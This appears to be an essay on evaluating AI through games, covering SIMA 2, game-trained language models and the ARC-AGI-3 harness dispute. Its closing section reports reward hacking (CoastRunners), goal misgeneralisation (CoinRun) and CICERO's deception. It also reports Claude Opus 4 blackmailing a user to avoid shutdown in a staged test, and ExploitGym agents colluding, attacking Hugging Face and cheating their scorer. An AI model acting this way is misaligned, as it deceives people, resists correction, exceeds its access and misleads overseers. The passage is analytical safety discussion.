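DeepMind had already tried another approach to transfer in XLand, a 2021 project in which software generated the terrain, objects and goals of a 3D playground. This let researchers train an agent on hundreds of thousands of different games and then test it on others they had held back. The adaptive agent, from 2023, could also improve during a test. Its connections stayed fixed, but it had a memory of its recent attempts, and over a few tries it got better at an unfamiliar task about as quickly as people did. The Atari programs had lacked this kind of fast learning. However, every XLand game had the same physics and kinds of objects, so each new game combined familiar parts in a new way.

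Commercial video games vary much more. *SIMA 2* (DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) adapted a small version of the company's language model Gemini to play them from the screen, with a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team trained the model mainly on recordings of people playing, paired with instructions such as "Go to the campfire". A larger Gemini model added written reasoning to some of the recordings, and the team then trained the small model further with reinforcement learning. In the seven commercial games and three research environments used for training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

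The team measured success rates in two of the games it had kept out of training, ASKA (a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024) and Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of task at least once, compared with two for SIMA 1. Minecraft is the weaker test, because Gemini had learned from the large amount of material about it on the internet.

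General knowledge alone was not enough, though. Without game training, the same small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger one at 7.0%. SIMA 1 had game training but little general knowledge, and did poorly in new games. SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 differ in other ways, but these results suggest that SIMA 2 needed both general knowledge and game training.

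People who had never played the two games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team described SIMA 2 as approaching this level, but warned against reading too much into the comparison because people often ran out of time, while SIMA 2 tended to explore badly. People learned so much in two or three tasks that the team no longer counted them as beginners, so any near-parity applies only to the first few minutes of a new game.

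SIMA 2 could improve with further training. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts out of 100. SIMA 2 at first scored 50, the passing mark, or higher on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience. Since the training used the same kind of score as the test, some of the gain may come from learning what the scoring model rates highly. This concern applies less to a second result: when a person told the improved agent what to do next, it got far enough in an hour to build a shelter, well beyond the original SIMA 2.

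The team also let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes from Genie 3, DeepMind's generator of interactive worlds, and then tested it in natural landscapes. It improved on most of the new tasks, which mainly involved finding the way to something.

This training made the model worse at some other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. DeepMind called this a minor regression, which seems to understate the drop in the science score.

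### Better mathematics after tic-tac-toe

Other researchers have reported the opposite effect, in which training on games makes a language model better at mathematics. Their models learned mainly by reinforcement learning and wrote out their reasoning before each move.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models play themselves at tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and a simple trading game. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Because one seat can have an advantage, training subtracted each seat's average result from its reward. If the first player averages 0.3, a win for that player counts as 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

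Nobody gave the models mathematics problems during this training, but their average scores rose on eight tests of mathematics and other academic reasoning:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

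Liu and colleagues compared self-play with other ways of using the games. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score to 39.7%, about half the gain from self-play. Training against a fixed opponent helped at first, but progress levelled off as the model found ways to exploit that opponent. The researchers also had another language model label the reasoning in games and in mathematics solutions. It found case-by-case reasoning in 72% of the late games and 71% of the solutions. These similar rates are consistent with a habit carrying over, but they don't prove that the games produced it.

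Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, used a model that accepts pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It learned Snake, in which two snakes compete for apples on a grid, and a puzzle about whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training on both, it scored 50.6% on visual mathematics problems, up from 47.7%, and 57.1% on geometry, up from 44.8%. Control experiments with Snake alone show more about where the gains came from:

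| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | Sums about pictures of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with random moves marked as correct | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Imitation | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning hints | 48.0% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning hints | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |

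Random rewards achieved very little, so the model did have to learn something about the game. But the hints were partly mathematical. One told the model to find the nearest apple by calculating the Manhattan distance, the number of steps along the grid. Without the hints, Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points. Most of the average gain came from the blocks test, and models can improve on that test without training on a game. Six other models trained from the same starting point on reasoning problems also improved on it, to between 65% and 83%.

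Xie and colleagues also tested their model on seven Atari games it had not been trained on, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. The total is the sum of raw points from different games, and 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. The score fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout and did not change in Pong.

### Later tests of the same idea

Two papers from autumn 2026 test the idea with more games and better comparisons. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one network, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters. Its average result on new rounds of those games rose from 0.01 to 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its score on 3,100 reasoning problems, including algebra, geometry and puzzles, rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. When the network was trained by the same method on 100 mathematics problems instead, it scored 62.3%, and with 100 programming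 problems it scored 59.0%. The lead of game training over mathematics training was small but probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points. The changes on separate tests of competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, returned to SPIRAL's three games but added a stage before self-play. In it, each model imitated the moves and written reasoning of a much larger one, Qwen3-32B. For comparison, other copies imitated the same large model as it solved ordinary reasoning problems, or as it played a collection of 29 families of games, most of them invented by a language model. These are the average scores on 13 tests after imitation:

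| Model | Before | SPIRAL's games | Ordinary problems | 29 families of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 67.2% | 70.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 42.7% | 53.7% | 47.9% |

Training on SPIRAL's games helped three models about as much as training on ordinary problems, and didn't help the fourth. A wider range of games helped more. When Li and colleagues removed the written reasoning and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8%, so the benefit came from imitating how the larger model reasoned. Self-play on SPIRAL's games then added between 0.2 and 1.9 points.

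Games still have a practical advantage, because a program can generate new ones and score them by their rules, without anyone writing an answer key. For the ordinary problems, Li and colleagues used datasets that came with correct answers.

### New skill or old skill drawn out

A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including mathematics, before it plays its first game. Training on games might give it a new skill or make it use one it already had.

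SPIRAL's results mostly suggest the second. The large gains went to "base" models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The two models that already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The choice of games also mattered little. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4% after training only on Kuhn poker, a three-card game that contains very little mathematics. That training gave about nine-tenths of the gain from all three games. Before training, this model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against a Gemini model, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. The model had probably learned more about tic-tac-toe than its win rate suggests, and was bad at turning what it had learned into a usable move.

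Researchers can look for hidden skill more directly by letting the original model try many times. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. Training that raises its success rate on the first attempt to 60% is a big practical improvement, but the model could already solve the problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts, and that habits such as checking an answer are present before reinforcement learning. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects mathematics problems that base models failed to solve, and several models trained by reinforcement learning did not do substantially better on them. These studies concern reinforcement learning in general, and mostly training on mathematics.

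Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model trained only on logic puzzles, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The share of hard mathematics problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%, so it did more than become more reliable on problems it could already solve easily. But a model that can solve a problem once in a hundred attempts would usually fail within 32, so it may have had some of this ability before training. The worked examples may also have taught it something that reinforcement learning alone would not. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question "actively debated" but argues that the apparently contradictory findings can be reconciled.

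The experiments that trained language models on games seem mainly to have drawn out skill the models already had. The Atari programs, by contrast, started from random play and learned everything they could do from the game. When a language model improves at mathematics after playing poker, the gain depends at least as much on what it had already read as on the game. This matters when judging danger from a low score, which can mean that nobody has yet trained the model to use what it knows. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 400 rounds of training on a three-card poker game were enough to raise its mathematics scores.

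## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar puzzle games as a test of general ability

Both high and low scores depend on training. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, used this observation as the starting point for a new definition of intelligence.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise skill as far as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. Agent57, for example, passed the human reference on the Atari game Skiing after about 41 years of play. A person who reached the same score in an afternoon would be equally skilled but a better learner. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns limited experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks nobody prepared it for.

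This definition explains why it is usually safe to infer competence from performance in people but not, as Brooks had warned, in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it through some more general ability that could also have been used to learn other things. Chollet argued that with a chess program, the general intelligence belongs to the researchers who wrote it. The definition also answers the complaint that critics change the standard whenever a machine succeeds at something. For Chollet, no single task could have been enough, unless the task was to learn a broad range of new tasks.

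Chollet published a test along these lines, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's first models that reason at length before answering made rapid progress. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

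The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, suspects that some of this skill came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model can generate millions of such puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones. The evidence includes a reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 3 for green and 6 for magenta. These are the benchmark's color codes, but the foundation's instructions had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark.

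### 135 games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, uses games instead of still puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

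The designers built the games to require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things seem to pursue a goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. They also ran a million random moves on each game to make sure that luck alone would not beat any level after the tutorial.

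ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

### Ten human actions, a hundred AI actions

Each level that the AI finishes gets a score:

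level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Suppose the human reference player finished a level in 10 actions. An AI that also takes 10 actions scores 100%. One that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, the last two would score 50% and 10%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model isn't penalized for thinking longer before each one.

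Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. A program that matches the human reference on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 ≈ 67% for the game. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human reference on each gets 25%. The final score is the average over all the games.

At first no level could score above 100%. In April 2026 the foundation raised the limit for each level to 115%, so that one slow level would not spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. The score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

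### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

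ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 solves in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI later estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. Alberto was therefore wrong to write in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people "reliably score >90%", and the private games are even harder.

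Critics objected to both the human reference and the squared scoring. The reference was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By that standard, a player who finished every level with 1.5 times as many actions would score only 44%. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the headline comparison between people and machines "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers had chosen their measure to get the result they wanted. momom2 also complained that scores fall for performance below human level but don't reflect anything above it.

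Chollet replied to similar criticism online that the formula is meant to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. He pointed out that the formula resembles an established measure of robot navigation. He also noted that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas other AI tests often compare models with people who have doctorates.

Some evidence supports the reply about brute force. The program that won a preview contest in 2025 mostly searched for actions that changed the picture, and one of its creators told the podcaster Scarfe why this approach failed once the organisers began to score efficiency. The foundation partly conceded the point about the human reference. In April it replaced the second-best player as the reference with roughly the median of those who finished the level, because one lucky run could set an unfair standard.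 Together with the higher limit for each level, this raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

momom2 is right that the "100%" for people comes from how the designers selected the games. But the scoring rule doesn't explain why models did so badly at first. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. A model that finished everything, however clumsily, would therefore score at least 4%. The best model in March scored 0.5%, so it can't have finished many levels.

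### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

These are the main results of 2026. In the "standard" setup, a model keeps only its written replies from one move to the next. In the "adapted" setup, it also keeps its private reasoning.

| Date | Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
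| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Adapted | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted | Semi-private | 100% |

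In March, the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%, even lower than Claude Opus 4.6. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% that month in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%.

Chollet had guessed that a leading model would need about a year to master the test, depending on how much companies targeted it. GPT-6 Astra did so in under six months, at least with the adapted setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. On average it used about half as many actions as people did, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The official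 score doesn't reflect this lead because it is capped at 100%.

The model played fast but cost much more per game than the human testers. The standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game if spread over the 55 semi-private games. The human testers tried about nine games per session, so they cost less than $20 per game, even with the bonus for solving it.

### The model or the software around it

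A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions while it works. OpenAI began investigating the ARC-AGI-3 harness because GPT-5.6 Sol's score seemed too low for a model that had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) identified two causes. After every action, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. The model could look up what it had done but not why, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that its own products use, one that retains the reasoning and one that summarises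 old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text.

Some reports compared this 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The comparison is doubtful because OpenAI used the easier public games. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored both 13.3% and 38.3% on the same games, so the official result had understated what it could do.

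The foundation used such a basic harness because a person who knows the games can write hints into the software, or choose tools that happen to suit those games, and the score then partly measures that person's intelligence. As an extreme example, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, with no contribution from the model.

It also reported an early experiment with a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the public games. The harness let a model run code to search the record of its earlier moves. The foundation then tested the harness on public games that the researchers had not had access to. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both times.

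*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that the model could read the grids well enough, so the format of the test was not what held it back. The TR87 result supports this. The second is that a harness built for certain games does not carry over to others. The evidence for this is weaker, because the harness did carry over to TR87, which was not among the three games the Duke team had worked with. BP35 is also hard for people, and only two out of 14 solved it.

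After OpenAI's post, Chollet made a more useful distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He thought companies could use different settings if they clearly reported them and the cost.

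By this rule the adapted result for GPT-6 Astra is legitimate, because the adapter uses features available to any developer, but its size still surprised people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter.

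TNW's headline is overstated, however. Similar settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, and on easier games, so the harness can't account for most of Astra's 99.9%. With the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's criticism of the widely repeated comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% is better supported, because that comparison changes both the model and the harness.

Other companies have achieved similar results with an older model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% alone, cleared every level with a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes another harness, with which the same model scored 99.95%. Outside developers normally have access only to the public games. If these results come from that set, the developers could have studied the games beforehand, and the scores aren't comparable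 with the official ones. The results still show that Claude Opus 5 can do more with a harness than its 30.2% score indicated.

Which score matters depends on the question. To compare two models, evaluators should run them under the same conditions. But to judge what damage a system could do, they should look at the best result anyone gets with a realistic harness, because a person who misuses a model can choose the software around it.

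### Can training buy this skill too?

Chollet's argument that training can produce skill without general ability also applies to his own test. The scoring formula counts the actions a model takes in a game but not any earlier practice. A model might have trained on a million similar games, while the people tested had never seen one, and the score would not account for this difference.

The foundation tries to prevent this by keeping most of the games private and making them different from the public ones. That stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on the same kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Claude Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was in development after the format became public. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and there is no direct evidence that it trained the model on imitations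 of the games.

Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, saw some indirect evidence that Claude Opus 5 may have been trained on similar games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and another company's model, Kimi K3. Its lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

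Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a game with common mechanics is a poor test of novelty and that one bad result could be a fluke. Claude Opus 4.8 had also beaten its successor on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it trailed far behind overall. Ning later agreed that the newer model had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The model plausibly became better at unfamiliar puzzles in general, and improved more on the closely watched kind in ARC-AGI-3.

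In the foundation's own competition, entrants may design a system specifically for these games, but it has to run without an internet connection. Tufa Labs, the company behind the winner of the 2025 preview, won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that the runner-up was 1.4 points behind. These systems competed on a separate set of private games, so their scores can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Still, scores in this range evidently don't require a leading commercial model.

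### What a pass shows

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates" the test, and presented the launch as the beginning of the AGI era. The foundation disagreed. TNW quotes it as "not claiming that it is AGI", and quotes Knoop as saying that evidence for AGI was still lacking. According to ASCII, the foundation regards ARC-AGI-3 as a limited evaluation in closed environments.

In April the foundation had published its human results with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later a model closed the gap, and the foundation still saw no AGI. The two positions are compatible, though they may look like the moving of goalposts that Chollet had written about. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A machine falls short of that definition if people can quickly learn even one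 game that it can't, but learning all 135 games shows only that it meets the definition for those games.

The dispute over harnesses weakens the first half of that reasoning. A low score counts against general ability only if the test gives the model a fair chance to use what it has learned, and in July it did not. The "receipt" was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, even if the conclusion was correct for April's models.

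Other critics doubt Chollet's definition of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions like his may be so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to measuring general intelligence on a single scale also applies here, because the choice of games and the weight given to speed affect the ranking.

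GPT-6 Astra's other results give these doubts some support. Although it was much better at learning unfamiliar games than the model it replaced, both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of other tests. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in November and that users were complaining about its faults.

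The result is still much stronger evidence of general ability than any of the Atari scores. GPT-6 Astra used one network for 55 games it had not played before, worked out the rules of each during play, and usually did so in fewer moves than a person. This supports two of the steps from a score to a danger: from a skill to new tasks, and from a general method to one system that does many tasks. Training on similar games may have helped, but no amount of training enabled the Atari networks to learn a new game within a few dozen moves.

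ARC-AGI-3 gives much less support to the step to the open world. The player sees the whole grid, nothing happens while the player thinks, and many games have an undo key. Each game also has a definite way to win. The player has to guess what the designers wanted, but finishing a level confirms the guess, and a wrong guess wastes only a few moves.

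## When trained agents pursue the wrong goal

Outside puzzle games like those in ARC-AGI-3, an agent that has inferred the wrong goal may never get feedback that reveals the mistake. A very capable agent can pursue something its designers did not intend until somebody notices. If this can happen on a large enough scale, the fifth step in the argument, from capability to harm, doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. Researchers found small cases of this in games years before any agent could do much damage.

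### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

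Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the behavior to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant goal. Such rewards sped up OpenAI's Dota training, but they can also change which strategy earns the most reward. Suppose finishing a race takes one minute and earns 200 points from 20 targets worth 10 points each. Moving in a small circle that hits three targets every five seconds earns 12 × 30 = 360 points in the same minute, so an agent that maximizes points should circle instead of finishing the race.

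A known way to avoid this particular mistake is to give every position on the course a value, such as the distance covered so far. The boat gains points when the value of its position rises and loses them when it falls. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that returns to where it started has gained and lost equal amounts, so going in circles earns nothing.

OpenAI's boat is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Careful design alone may not prevent it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change in behavior can raise one while lowering the other. If the agent can use any strategy, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only when one of them never varies or both rank all behavior identically. So almost any simplified score leaves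 some room for hacking, though training may never find the strategies that exploit it. The paper also proves that useful unhackable pairs always exist for some limited sets of strategies.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a simple game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

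During training, getting the coin and running to the right-hand wall earned the same reward, so training did not favor the goal the designers intended. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal.

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation differ in how much reward the agent gets while it misbehaves. OpenAI's boat scored more points than people did because its reward favoured the wrong behaviour. The CoinRun agent had the right reward but had learned a different goal, so it ran past the coin, the only thing worth points, and scored nothing. Anyone watching the boat in training could have seen the problem, but the CoinRun agent's problem was not visible in training because it reached the coin as intended.

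The Pong network's shortcut of following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball also went unnoticed in training. But that network played badly once the paddle stopped moving, whereas the CoinRun agent kept most of its skill. This makes CoinRun more worrying as a sign of potential harm, because a system that breaks down in new conditions is often easy to spot and unlikely to achieve much.

It is less clear how fully the agent ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. With the coin moved, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers thought the 3.6-point difference could come simply from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by placing an invisible coin to measure how often their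 agent would run into one by accident. The agent missed the real coin less often than the invisible one, which suggests that it had learned a slight attraction to coins.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, and the more often they did so, the less often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to collect them anywhere. The designers knew what to vary in this game because they knew which two goals they had confused. With a general-purpose agent, designers might not think of the difference between the intended goal and the learned one until it had caused trouble.

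### CICERO's promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves at the same time, so players can break their promises. In November 2022 Meta presented CICERO, a program that combined a language model with a planner. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit those plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

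Meta had tried to make CICERO honest, partly by training it on messages that matched what their senders later did, and described it as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a survey of AI deception published in 2024. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a plan to trick England. It then offered to defend England if anyone moved into the North Sea, and told Germany that England had been fooled and the attack could go ahead.

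Some of CICERO's broken promises have an innocent explanation. Its planner recalculated moves during negotiations, so a message could match the plan when CICERO sent it and be false a minute later. That doesn't easily explain the England case, where CICERO had arranged the trick beforehand. Park and colleagues avoided the question of CICERO's intent by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

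They have a good case by that definition, but Diplomacy's rules allow lying and players expect it, so the game provides little evidence about whether a system would deceive people elsewhere. It does show how a program that chooses its moves in order to win can be dishonest even when its designers want it to be honest.

### Toy agents with no reach

Sceptics can accept all three results and still deny that they are much evidence of danger. The boat and the coin are toy examples, which researchers picked because they went wrong in an interesting way. Nobody has counted the agents that learned what their designers wanted. The boat that circles a lagoon is also just repeating actions that training made more likely, with no desire for points. Calling this a "goal" may suggest a mind with plans. McDermott complained about the same habit in the naming of programs.

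This objection is right that the boat has no inner life, but an agent can do harm without one. The safety of a person on a real boat depends on whether it keeps steering into the same place and whether it adjusts when something gets in the way. The CoinRun agent adjusted to changing obstacles while it ran to the wall, and "goal" is a reasonable short description of that behavior.

The stronger objection is that none of these agents could affect anything outside a game. Stuart Russell agreed in 2015, when he told Quanta Magazine about "wire-heading", in which a system goes into the Atari console and physically changes whatever produces the score. DQN could not do this because it had no robot arm and could act only within the game. Russell thought it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN would never stop trying to increase its score, but harder to prove that a system able to reach the scoring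 mechanism would leave it alone. The limit that kept DQN from tampering with its score would not protect anyone from an agent with wider access.

For some years the evidence on more capable systems came mostly from staged tests, which had their own problems. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that a July 2025 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute compared many of these tests to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which excited researchers read too much into anecdotes. In the best-known test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. The researchers were trying to produce blackmail, and they closed off the model's other options until they got it. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended this as a deliberately shocking demonstration of what could happen. That is a fair purpose, but such a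 test can't show how often a model would behave this way when nobody was trying to make it do so.

### Twelve hundred agents and one scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and submit hidden data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

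The cheating usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible. The benchmark's developers had not realised that some of the weaknesses they specified could not be used to break in. These agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), they had a method that would produce the right answer to any task.

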